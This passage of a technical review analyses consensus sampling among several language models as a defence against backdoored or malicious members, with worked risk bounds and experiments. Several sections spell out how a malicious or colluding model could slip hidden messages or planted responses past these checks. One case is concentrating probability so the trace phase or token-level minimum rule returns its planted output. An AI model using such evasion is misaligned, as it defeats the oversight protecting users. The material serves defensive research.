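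Several other proposals use a small model as a common reference. Kalai and colleagues consider a small, weak model unlikely to insert hidden messages or other harms that are hard to detect. Large models could give it short hints, and the small model would write the answer. If each member is the small model with a hint from a different large model, a malicious hint affects only one member, and the others can still veto the result. But a hint is most useful when it contains an idea that the small model and the other hints lack, and such a hint also pushes its member furthest from the rest. Putting all the hints into one prompt would avoid this disagreement but give up the veto. Even a five-token hint can carry a 67-bit card number if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

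Large models could instead check the small model's answers and reject the bad ones. This works only if the small model produces a good answer often enough. If it finds a mathematical proof once in a million attempts, the system would need about a million attempts to return one.

Training the large models to stay close to the small one would avoid that waste but might make them less capable. Research on speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster, gives some idea of how soon small and large models disagree. A small model drafts several tokens, and the system keeps them up to the first one that the large model rejects. In *Judge Decoding* (2025), the standard test accepted about six tokens at a time from a draft model with 8 billion parameters, whether the large model had 70 billion or 405 billion. In one example, the test rejected a correct answer from GPT-4o after two words.

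Good text can fail such a test because the other model would have worded it differently. *Alignment-Augmented Speculative Decoding with Alignment Sampling and Conditional Verification* (2025) found that about 45% of draft tokens taken from the prompt differed from the model's own first choice, and that the model accepted these far less often than the rest. A large model that stayed close to a small one would have to give up some of its own phrasing, which may not matter much, but it would probably also give up some of its better answers, which would matter.

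Vyas and colleagues gave all their image models the same random noise during training, and the models then produced similar pictures when they started from the same noise. The noise is independent of the training images, so it can't reveal a protected work. But this method requires a single developer to control all the training, and even with the shared noise they set k at 500.

The slack factor $2^L$ described earlier needs no retraining, but it adds risk. In the medical test at s = 1, going from one accepted draw in 1,200 to about one in ten would require L ≥ 7. Abstention over 20 rounds would then be a little over 10%, but the ceiling on risk would rise from 20 to 2,560 times the safest member's risk. For an accidental match with a 67-bit message, the ceiling would still be only about $2^{-56}$. For harmful medical advice, it would exceed 100%, because the safest member gave such advice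 in 2.5% of its answers and 20 rounds already allow a risk of 50% without any slack.

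## How should the cost be measured against the individual models?

The cost of consensus is a difference between two systems, so its size depends on what the developer would otherwise have used. That could be the safest member model, the most helpful one, or the uniform mixture. It could also be a single model made by training on all the members' data at once or by merging, which averages the changes that training made to the members' weights. Researchers also compare with the average member, although this is a statistic that no one can run as a system.

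The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. Each system receives 100 requests, and any response that is neither useful nor harmful is poor or missing.

| System | Useful | Harmful | Consensus compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, the most helpful | 88 | 10 | 8 fewer useful, 8 fewer harmful |
| Model B | 81 | 4 | 1 fewer useful, 2 fewer harmful |
| Model C, the safest | 71 | 1 | 9 more useful, 1 more harmful |
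| Average member, or uniform mixture | 80 | 5 | as many useful, 3 fewer harmful |
| One model trained on all the data | 86 | 7 | 6 fewer useful, 5 fewer harmful |
| Consensus | 80 | 2 | |

Consensus loses no helpfulness compared with the average member model. Compared with model A, it loses one useful response for every harmful one it prevents. It is more helpful than model C but less safe.

The average member and the uniform mixture share a row because the mixture uses each model equally often, so its expected rate of any outcome is the mean of the members' rates. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) points out that the mixture also takes little compute, because it runs only one model per request.

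Kalai and colleagues state their guarantee relative to the s safest members. This is a strong promise, but a developer who doesn't know which members those are can't deploy them instead. Their experiments use the uniform mixture as the baseline, which is a weak one because few developers would pick a model at random for each request when they could run the one with the best scores. A claim that consensus sacrifices nothing is much more convincing if it also holds against the most helpful member.

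The choice of comparator also matters in real results. In the medical test by Narang and colleagues with one harmful and three sound members, the token-level minimum rule gave bad advice in 10% of its 80 responses. That is about a third less than the four members' average of 15.3%, but the safest member gave bad advice only 2.5% of the time. The single model trained on all the data reached 21.3% and the merged model 6.3%, so merging did better than the minimum rule in this test. On the intent task, all these systems scored between 85% and 87%, so the choice of comparator hardly mattered.

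Whether a combination beats an individual model can also depend on how much computation each is allowed. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) examined systems in which several models propose answers and another model combines them. On a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, six individual models scored between 25.4 and 53.1, with a mean of about 37. Combining answers from different models scored 59.1, more than the best of the six, but combining several answers from that best model alone scored 65.7. These systems don't require agreement, so the result isn't direct evidence about a veto. It does show that a system that makes many model calls should be compared with an individual model that is also allowed many calls.

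### Dividing by all requests or by the answers returned

Suppose a system receives 100 requests, answers 50 and gets 5 of those wrong. Its error rate is 5% of all requests and 10% of the answers it returned. The first figure is the chance that a request gets a wrong answer, and the second is the chance that a returned answer is wrong.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, define both measures for a system that samples several chains of reasoning from one model and answers only if the vote among them is strong enough. The confident-error rate is the share of all requests that receive a wrong answer. Selective accuracy is the share of returned answers that are right. Coverage links them:

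$$\text{selective accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{confident-error rate}}{\text{coverage}}$$

In the example this is $1 - 0.05/0.50 = 90\%$. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) calls the remaining 10% the selective risk. Kalai and colleagues bound a different risk, whose denominator is all requests, as in the confident-error rate.

A system can lower its confident-error rate by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first has a confident-error rate of 0.05% and the second has a rate of 8%, but the first correctly answers only 4.95% of all questions, while the second correctly answers 72%. Neither measure shows which model is better at abstaining when it would be wrong, because the second might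 also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Any single score over all requests must assign a value to abstentions. As Zhang and colleagues note, overall accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers treats it as a right one, and accuracy minus that rate places it halfway between the two. None of these values is correct in general, because the harm of an abstention depends on what the user does next. A user who doesn't get a picture of a lighthouse loses only the picture, while one who gets no answer about chest pain may wait at home instead of seeking care.

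*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice, and included an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models' advice. Over 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. On these cases, a system that always abstained would have a confident-error rate of zero but could still leave more patients in danger than the worst model. A doctor who gets no answer can ask someone else, so 37% probably overstates the risk for a system with a good fallback.

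### Comparing systems at the same coverage

A risk-coverage curve avoids putting a value on abstention. It plots the selective risk at every level of coverage. A developer varies the coverage by making the system answer more or less readily. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given a penalty for each error and each refusal. A system whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better whatever the penalties are. Common summaries of the curve are the area under it, where less is better, and the selective risk at a fixed coverage, such as 80% or 90%.

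When a system has no adjustable threshold and so gives only a single point, Zhang and colleagues adjust the other system until it answers the same share of questions, then compare the two. They also separate the effect of better answers from the effect of withholding answers. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong. A new method corrects 8 of those errors but spoils 3 right answers, and it withholds 20 answers, 15 of which would have been wrong. That leaves $30 - 5 - 15 = 10$ errors among 80 answers. Better answers removed a net 5 errors, and withholding removed 15.

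Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of changing answers from the effect of withholding them in TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. TruthRL's advantage over a good external confidence score came almost entirely from better answers. Under both methods, about 84% of the withheld answers were originally wrong. Consensus rules should be evaluated the same way, because they also both change and withhold answers, and a single score combines the two effects.

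The simplest check on withholding is to compare it with random abstention. If a model is right 80% of the time and discards a fifth of its answers at random, its confident-error rate falls from 20% to 16%. Its selective accuracy stays at 80%, because discarding at random doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Gu and colleagues prove that abstention raises selective accuracy only if the system keeps a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Let $p$ be the accuracy without abstention. The gain is then

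$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(\text{share of right answers kept} - \text{share of wrong answers kept})}{\text{coverage}}$$

If the same model keeps 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its coverage is still 80%, but its selective accuracy rises by $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.10$, to 90%. If it abstains at random, it keeps equal shares of its right and wrong answers, and the gain is zero.

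In consensus sampling, lowering the number of rounds, R, has the same effect on a single prompt as abstaining at random. The unsafe share of the returned answers doesn't change, so the risk-coverage curve is flat. Over many prompts, a low R withholds more answers on the prompts where the models overlap least. That improves the remaining answers only if low overlap tends to go with bad answers, but overlap also falls for harmless reasons such as length and wording.

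The intent task gives a rough idea of how well this works. With one harmful and three sound members, going from s = 3 to s = 1 left 34 of the 360 requests unanswered and cut the number of wrong answers from 46 to 37. If the stricter setting had only withheld answers and changed none, 9 of those 34 would have been wrong and 25 right, so it would have withheld nearly three right answers for every wrong one. Withholding 34 answers at random would have removed about 4 wrong ones. The stricter setting did somewhat better than that, but the two runs sampled different answers, and a difference of five could easily be luck.

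### The joke-and-medical-advice experiment

The experiment by Narang and colleagues shows how these measures affect a real comparison. Five of the six members learned from harmful medical advice and one from sound advice. About 30% of the training examples taught the members to end with a joke, which served as the useful behaviour that consensus should keep. The researchers sent each system 16 medical questions 20 times each, or 320 requests per system. A language model judged whether the advice was bad, and a text search checked whether the last line began with "Joke:".

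| System | Responses returned | With the joke | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | 320 | 0 | 3 |
| One model trained on all the data | 320 | 280 | 28 |
| Merged model | 320 | 268 | 43 |
| Token-level minimum | 320 | 257 | 22 |
| Base-relative token rule | 320 | 251 | 5 |
| Whole-output consensus, s = 1 | 89 | 81 | 2 |

The base-relative token rule changes the base model's probability for a token only when all the members moved it in the same direction. Compared with training one model on all the data, the rule lost 29 jokes and avoided 23 bad answers, or about 1.3 jokes lost per bad answer avoided. Switching from this rule to whole-output consensus lost another 170 jokes and avoided 3 more bad answers, or about 57 jokes lost per additional bad answer avoided.

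Whether losing 57 jokes to avoid one bad answer is too much depends on the harm. A developer might accept that loss if the bad answer were advice that could kill someone. But discarding the token rule's responses at random loses 251 jokes for every 5 bad answers avoided, or about 50 jokes per bad answer. If the token rule answered only 32% of requests, chosen at random, it would return about 81 jokes, the same as whole-output consensus, but about 1.6 bad answers instead of 2.

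Matching coverage changes the comparison slightly. If the token rule answered only 89 requests, chosen at random, it would return about 70 jokes and 1.4 pieces of bad advice. Of the 89 responses that whole-output consensus returned, 81 contained the joke (91%, against 78% for the token rule) and 2 gave bad advice. Whole-output consensus seems to have selected for the joke, which every member had learned, but there is no sign that it selected for sound advice any better than the token rule did. The ranking on bad advice depends on the denominator. Whole-output consensus gave bad advice on 0.6% of all requests, against 1.6% for the token rule, but its rate among returned responses was 2.2%, against the same 1.6%.

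These counts are too small to settle which system is safer. One more bad answer from whole-output consensus would raise the number of jokes lost per bad answer avoided from 57 to 85, and one fewer would lower it to about 43. If every response is treated as independent, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is 0.6% to 7.8% for 2 bad answers in 89, and 0.7% to 3.6% for 5 in 320. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 320 requests repeat only 16 questions, and a model that answers a question badly once will probably do so again.

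The joke is also a poor measure of helpfulness. The search checks only how the last line begins, so a response can pass with a bad joke, a useless answer or even harmful advice. The lost jokes show that users lost responses, but not how good those responses were. The counts also leave out the proven bound on risk that whole-output consensus provides, which matters most for harms too rare to appear in 320 requests.

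Narang and colleagues published no scores for the six individual members in this experiment, so the table can't show what was lost by using consensus instead of the most helpful or the safest member. The base model gave 3 bad answers, which suggests that an unmodified model would have been about as safe as whole-output consensus and would have answered everything, but without ever telling a joke.

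### What carries over from research on refusals

Researchers who study single models face a similar problem, because a model can look safe by refusing too much. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often each of 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe responses to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.16%.

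A high abstention rate doesn't show that a consensus system is safe, so a study needs harmless prompts to measure how much help users lose, as well as risky ones to measure how much harm they avoid. Testing only on harmful prompts can also distort rankings. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes a method for merging models, used safety benchmarks that contained only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100. The paper therefore adds a balanced score that averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the acceptance rate on harmless ones, which would give such a model 50. For one family of models, removing safety from the overall average moved the proposed method from first place to third.

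The analogy is limited because a model writes a refusal, often in response to alarming words in the prompt, while an abstention results from disagreement between models. Consensus can also return refusals, which Narang and colleagues count towards coverage. This could matter a great deal because stock refusals are short and similarly worded, so they probably overlap more than real answers do. Suppose two models each refuse a prompt 20% of the time in exactly the same words, and their other answers overlap by only 5%. The minimum rule then returns the refusal with probability 0.20 and an answer with probability 0.04, so about 83% of the returned responses are refusals. In the four-member medical tests, whole-output consensus returned no refusals, but the members almost never refused individually.

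Judges also add uncertainty. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same responses, the grades matched well on refusals but much less on whether a response was unsafe. A measured loss of coverage is therefore more reliable than a measured gain in safety, at least when a language model does the grading.

### What a study of consensus should report

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a good design. It tests councils of four models that answer a case separately and rank one another's answers, after which a chair writes the final answer. The council of leading commercial models diagnosed 95.0% of 100 cases correctly and had a harm rate of 10.0%, against averages of 90.8% and 22.5% for its members. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy was 0.45 to 8.05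 percentage points. The study also checks, case by case, which correct diagnoses the council gained and which it lost. This matters because a council that gains twelve cases and loses two has the same total as one that gains ten and loses none, but the patients in the two lost cases would have done better with the single model. The average is still a lenient comparison, because the best member could have scored above 95% even though the mean was 90.8%.

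A study of consensus would ideally report the following:

- The scores of every member on every measure. Readers can then work out the cost against the average, the safest and the most helpful member themselves. The study should also include a merged model or one trained on all the data, if the members' training allows it.
- Coverage, and every rate over both all requests and returned responses. In the four-member medical tests at s = 1, "no bad advice in 80 requests" sounds reassuring until one learns that the system returned only one or two responses.
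- A comparison at matched coverage, with random abstention as the minimum standard. A harder test would let the most helpful member withhold its least confident answers. This works for honest mistakes but not for sabotage, because a malicious model can be very confident in a planted response.
- Intervals suited to small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the usual normal approximation, which can be far too narrow. For no bad answers in two responses, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 66%. Repeated answers to the same question need a method that treats them as a group.
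- The variety of the responses, because a system can keep its average score while returning the same few answers over and over.
- The computation for each request, including failed ones. In the joke experiment, whole-output consensus abstained on 231 medical requests after 20 attempts each, so it wrote 4,620 candidates for those requests and returned none of them.

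## Can the system always answer and stay as safe?

Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS) returns one of the candidates instead of abstaining when consensus sampling has rejected them all. Cui, Fu, Pan and colleagues proposed RCS in December 2025 in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. They claim it answers every request with almost the same limit on risk as consensus sampling.

The first R rounds are the same as before, except that the system stores each rejected candidate with its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, the system enters what Cui and colleagues call the trace phase:

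1. It ranks the stored candidates by acceptance probability and keeps the top s, or all of them if R is no larger than s.
2. For each remaining candidate, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the member models gave it.
3. It returns the candidate with the largest sum.

The trace phase needs no further calls to the models, because the system already computed these probabilities when it tested the candidates.

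The second step counters an attack in which a malicious model gives good responses very low probabilities, which then count among the s smallest and reduce the chance of acceptance. In the earlier example with four responses, model 3 gives the harmless response B a probability of zero. The sum in step 2 leaves out that zero and includes only the 0.40 from model 2. But a malicious model can also exploit this step by giving its own planted response a high probability. The largest probability for the unsafe response D is 0.90, higher than for any harmless response, so D is chosen whenever it passes the first step.

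### What the trace phase does to risk

Rejected candidates are worse on average than fresh ones. In the example, D makes up 31% of all draws but 60% of the rejected ones. With s = 2 and R = 3, the trace phase returns D if at least two of the three stored candidates are D, counting repeats separately. That happens 65% of the time. About 12% of requests reach the trace phase, so RCS returns D for 9.6% of all requests, compared with 1.7% for consensus sampling.

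A simpler way to answer every request is to keep drawing until the system accepts something. In the example, this returns D only 2.0% of the time and takes 1.98 rounds on average, against 1.74 for RCS. But its average number of rounds is $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that a single round returns an answer. At $Z = 0.01$ the system would need 100 rounds on average, so RCS is most attractive when the models agree least.

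Cui and colleagues derive this limit on the risk of RCS:

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; R \cdot \big(\text{mean risk of the } s \text{ safest models}\big) + (1-Z)^R \cdot \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The inequality is correct. In the example it gives 3% + 7.8% = 10.8%, slightly above the true 9.6%.

They then treat the second term as negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as a security parameter grows and R grows with it. They argue that this follows from $Z$ being greater than zero. This works for a fixed $Z$ and enough rounds, but a positive $Z$ can still be tiny. At $Z = 0.01$, $(1-Z)^R$ is still 91% after nine rounds. Bringing it below 1% takes 459 rounds, and by then the first term allows 459 times the safe models' mean risk.

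The optimality theorem also shows that a rule that always answers cannot do much better, since its worst-case risk factor is at least $1/Z$. At $Z = 0.01$ that factor is at least 100, so no such rule can guarantee a risk of at most nine times the safe models' risk plus a negligible amount.

Experiments by Cui and colleagues show how large the extra term can be. Consensus sampling abstained in 71.8% of their tests with a safe majority. The trace phase begins exactly when consensus sampling would abstain, so the factor assumed to be negligible was about 0.72 on average.

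The image test by Kalai and colleagues, where one of the three sources hid a card number in every picture, allows another check, because the relevant probabilities follow from its design. Consensus sampling accepts an ordinary picture 75% of the time and practically never accepts one with a hidden number, so two thirds of the rejected pictures contain one. Each of these had a probability of 1 under its own source, so it beats any ordinary picture in the last step. The calculated results for RCS at s = 2 are as follows:

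| R | Requests reaching the trace phase | Trace phases returning a hidden number | Requests returning a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 89% | 22% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 59% | 3.7% |

Consensus sampling would return practically no hidden numbers at any of these settings. At R = 1, RCS returns its only candidate whatever the acceptance probability, so it is identical to the uniform mixture. At R = 2, the first step removes nothing because R is no larger than s. The same could happen in larger groups, because Cui and colleagues set s just above half the number of models. The first step therefore has no effect whenever there are at least twice as many models as rounds.

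### Variants that abstain, learn or use scores

One variant flips a coin after R failures and either abstains or enters the trace phase. By the definition of risk used so far, the coin flip makes RCS safer because it halves the extra term. In the image test at R = 3, the system would abstain on about 6% of requests and return a hidden number for 4.6% of all requests instead of 9.3%. Cui and colleagues describe the variant as more efficient than RCS but somewhat less safe. It is less safe only if an abstention counts as a failure of safety.

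A second variant, F-RCS, uses feedback. After each answer, the system records which model gave that answer the highest probability. If someone later finds the answer unsafe, the system leaves that model out for similar requests. In simulations by Cui and colleagues, about 90% of the models F-RCS flagged were unsafe.

This could work well for harms that eventually become visible, such as a security hole that an attacker exploits. It does little about hidden messages that nobody ever finds, and it can't prevent the first unsafe answer. Mistakes also matter more in small groups. If the system wrongly removes one of two safe models from a group of three, the safe models lose their majority.

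Cui and colleagues also sketch a version for commercial models whose probabilities are not available. Each model would instead score how strongly it supports each candidate. This would make RCS usable with many more models, but the proofs would no longer apply because they require true probabilities.

### The simulation results

Cui and colleagues ran 8,000 repetitions. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, and simulated the unsafe models by perturbing those distributions. In one setting most of the models were safe, in another about half were unsafe, and in the third the unsafe models colluded.

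Their main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of all requests that the system answers with a response written by a safe model, so abstentions lower it. With a safe majority, the safe rate was 82.9% for RCS and 20.4% for consensus sampling. Averaged over all three settings, the rate for RCS was about six times as high. The last column below gives the share of answered requests instead.

| Setting | System | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer | Safe models' share of answers |
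|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 72% |
| | RCS | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% | 83% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 58% |
| | RCS | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% | 81% |
| Collusion | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 9% |
| | RCS | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 68% |

When only answered requests count, RCS loses most of its advantage in the setting with a safe majority but keeps a large advantage in the other two. However, it also returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models per request in the first and third settings, and about 1.6 times as many in the second. The recomputed shares are ratios of averages over many group sizes and values of R, so the gap between 72% and 83% may not hold in every test.

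Nobody judged the content of any answer, and which model wrote an answer is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Consensus sampling's output has the same distribution as if the safe models had written every candidate. In the example with four responses, model 3 writes about 7% of the accepted answers, but only 2% of the accepted answers are D. Most of model 3's accepted answers are the harmless response A. The 9% under collusion is therefore compatible with the proven limit on risk, although it does show that the colluding models strongly influenced which answers were accepted.

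RCS is still much safer than choosing a model at random. When half the models are unsafe, random choice would give a safe rate of about 50%, compared with 81.5% for RCS. RCS and consensus sampling have the same first R rounds, so the difference between their results comes from the trace phase. With a safe majority, the trace phase replaced 71.8 abstentions per 100 requests with 62.5 answers from safe models and 9.3 from unsafe ones. Safe models therefore wrote 87% of the trace-phase answers, compared with 72% of the answers that consensus sampling accepted.

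That is the opposite of the image calculation, where most trace-phase answers contain a hidden number, probably because the simulated unsafe models did not put nearly all their probability on one planted response. The trace phase favours whichever candidate has the strongest backing from a few models, so an attacker who knew the rule would concentrate probability on one response. RCS may do well against clumsy attackers, but its risk depends on how attackers behave in a way that the limit for consensus sampling does not.

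### When an answer is worth the risk

Cui and colleagues borrow the terms "safety" and "liveness" from distributed computing, where groups of servers have to agree despite faults. Safety means the system never does something wrong, and liveness means it eventually makes progress. The two also conflict in distributed computing. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) notes that larger quorums, which require more servers to agree, improve safety, but fewer failures are then enough to stop progress.

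People use language models to get work done, and Cui and colleagues argue that abstaining is unacceptable in ordinary tasks such as mathematics, medical diagnosis and programming. A system that left 72% of these requests unanswered would be close to useless. Its users might also turn to a single unprotected model, in which case the abstention would have prevented nothing. But the experiments used only harmful requests, so they don't show how often RCS would give a useful answer to an ordinary one.

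The case for declining to answer is strongest where people act on wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors trained in using AI, in which flawed recommendations from a language model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, argue that confident errors are the most serious failure in medicine and that a system should hand over to a clinician any question it can't answer.

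Their own system, ProbeGuard, takes the opposite approach to RCS. It builds on a method that samples eight answers from one model and retrieves more evidence when they disagree, for up to eight rounds. If the answers still disagree, ProbeGuard abstains. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Wang and colleagues found that the error rate rose with the number of rounds needed to reach agreement. This suggests that persistent disagreement can be a useful warning, although the result comes from repeatedly sampling one model rather than seeking consensus among several.

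The simulation gives a rough idea of the trade-off when RCS gives an answer in place of an abstention. With a safe majority, the trace phase added about 6.7 answers from safe models for each answer from an unsafe model. Under collusion, it added about 4.0. Someone using the system to draft emails might accept either ratio, at least if the unsafe models' answers were merely poor, but a hospital probably would not if those answers included dangerous advice.

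A developer could also return trace-phase answers with a warning that the models did not agree, so that a doctor would know to check them. The warning would not protect against hidden messages, because a picture with a card number hidden in it leaks the number whether or not anyone trusts the picture.

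## What changes when agreement is checked token by token?

A system that checks agreement at every token loses only the disputed words when its models disagree. Each model receives the prompt and the text written so far, then computes probabilities for the next token. The consensus rule combines these into one distribution, and the system draws a token from it. Every model then continues from the same text, even if it would have chosen a different token.

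Token-level rules could avoid both prefixes in the prefix test, where one member had learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Suppose the first member gives "Eagle" a probability of 0.97, "Topaz" 0.0001 and the ordinary opening "Regular" 0.01, and the second member reverses the probabilities of the two prefixes. The minimum rule uses the lower probability for each token, which is 0.0001 for each prefix and 0.01 for "Regular", so "Regular" becomes a hundred times as likely as either prefix. After that, the members' predictions differ little, and both have learned to end with a joke. In the real test, Narang and colleagues found that 305 of 320 responses under the minimum rule ended with a joke and none began with a prefix.

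### Two ways to settle a dispute

Let $h$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $\pi_i(v \mid h)$ be the probability that member $i$ gives token $v$. The token-level minimum rule scores each token by the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the scores to add up to 1:

$$s_{\min}(v \mid h) = \min_i \pi_i(v \mid h), \qquad \pi_{\min}(v \mid h) = \frac{s_{\min}(v \mid h)}{\sum_u s_{\min}(u \mid h)}$$

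The denominator is the members' overlap at that token.

The base-relative minimum rule also uses the base model, from which the developer fine-tuned every member. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model's probability and $\Delta_i = \pi_i - \pi_0$ the change that fine-tuning made in member $i$. The score before rescaling is

$$s_{\Delta}(v \mid h) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(v \mid h) + \min_i \Delta_i(v \mid h) & \text{if every } \Delta_i > 0 \\ \pi_0(v \mid h) + \max_i \Delta_i(v \mid h) & \text{if every } \Delta_i < 0 \\ \pi_0(v \mid h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

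If every member raised the token's probability relative to the base model, the score is the lowest of the members' probabilities. If every member lowered it, the score is the highest. If the members disagree on the direction, or if any of them made no change, the score is the base model's probability. With two members, the score is the pointwise median of the base model's probability and the two members' probabilities.

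Narang and colleagues give two examples with three possible tokens, a, b and c. Each cell lists the three values in that order.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Member 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 |
| Member 2 | 0.38, 0, 0.62 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 |
| Minimum, before rescaling | 0.38, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 |
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.23 |
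| Base-relative, before rescaling | 0.38, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Base-relative | 0.30, 0.23, 0.47 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

In the first example, both members raised a and moved b and c in opposite directions, so the minimum rule leaves only a. If a starts a useful behaviour that both members learned, this is better than the base-relative rule, which chooses a only 30% of the time. But a could also start a fault that both members share. The minimum rule would then always choose a, even though neither member chose it more than half the time.

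In the second example, the members disagree about the direction of every change. Member 1 raised b from 0.30 to 0.92, possibly because of a fault in its data. The minimum scores total only 0.13, so rescaling lifts b from 0.05 to 0.38 and leaves c, the base model's most likely token, at 0.23. The base-relative rule restores the base model's probabilities exactly, including 0.30 for b.

Narang and colleagues recommend the minimum rule when keeping the useful behaviour matters most. When suppressing harm matters most, they recommend the base-relative rule, provided the base model is an acceptable fallback. The base-relative rule suits harms that fine-tuning introduces, but it can undo improvements that fine-tuning made. Suppose the base model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.10, safety training lowers it to 0.01 in two members, and a third member raises it. The minimum score is 0.01,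 but the base-relative score is back at 0.10.

### What rescaling does to the guarantee

Token-level rules answer nearly every request because they rescale at every step, and this weakens the limit on risk. Let $Z_t$ be the overlap at token $t$. The minimum rule produces a response $y$ of $T$ tokens with probability

$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\min_i \pi_i(y_t \mid h_t)}{Z_t} \;\le\; \frac{\min_i p_i(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

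The inequality holds because a member's probability for the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and the product of the lowest probabilities at each token can't exceed that. Without the denominator, the combined model would therefore give the response no more probability than the member that gives it the least. With an overlap of 0.98 at each of 200 tokens, the denominator is $0.98^{200} \approx 0.0176$, so the response can be up to about 57 times as likely as it is under that member.

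| Overlap at each token | Factor after 200 tokens | Factor after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.5 | 23,000 |
| 0.98 | 57 | 590 million |
| 0.95 | 28,500 | about $2 \times 10^{22}$ |

In Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling at s = 1, the corresponding factor is R, which the developer can fix in advance, whatever the length of the response. But the token-level factor depends on the prompt and grows as the text gets longer. The system already computes every $Z_t$, so it could track this factor and stop once it passed a chosen limit. Every response it returned would then stay within that limit, but the system would again leave some requests unanswered.

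As with extra rounds in consensus sampling, a factor of 57 hardly matters for an accidental match with a 67-bit message, but it makes the bound useless for bad advice that the safest member gives 2.5% of the time.

The bound is too pessimistic for most responses. In the earlier example of 500 independent choices between "do not" and "don't", the overlap of 0.9 at each choice gives a factor of nearly $10^{23}$, but a typical response is only about 23 times as likely under the token-level rule as under the member least likely to write it. The full factor applies to a response that uses "do not" all 500 times, because the same member has the lower probability at every choice.

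The safe member may give a planted response the lower probability at every step. Suppose a malicious member gives a planted token a probability of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for all other tokens, while the safe member gives the planted token 0.01. Taking the lower probability for each token gives the planted token 0.01 and all the others together at most 0.001. After rescaling, the planted token has a probability of at least about 91%. A member that concentrates its probability even further can steer one token after another. Consensus sampling would nearly always reject the planted response and, if it found nothing else, abstain.

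The prefix test doesn't rule out such an attack, because its members left enough probability for ordinary openings. Narang and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested sources that adapt their data to a known consensus rule. The base-relative rule should resist this attack better. Its score for a token always lies between the base model's probability and each member's, so if the safe member and the base model both give the planted token a probability of 0.01, the score stays at 0.01.

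Abstention doesn't disappear completely either, because if no token has a positive score, nothing remains to rescale. This happened when Narang and colleagues used commercial models that give probabilities for only a limited number of tokens at a time, five for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and up to twenty for Kimi K2.6. For each model, they ran two versions with different standing instructions and asked 200 questions about favourite animals. The minimum rule abstained 61 times with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 44 times with Kimi K2.6, while the base-relative rule abstained 20 times and once, respectively. The base-relative rule abstains less because a token needs to appear in only two of three lists, counting the base model's. The researchers chose mild instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct after stronger ones led to more abstention.

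### The same problem in copyright protection

Copyright researchers have studied a similar build-up of small allowances. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a strong model with a safe one trained without the copyrighted works. At each token, the combined distribution may differ from the safe model's by a limited amount. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, asks what these allowances guarantee when added up over a whole response.

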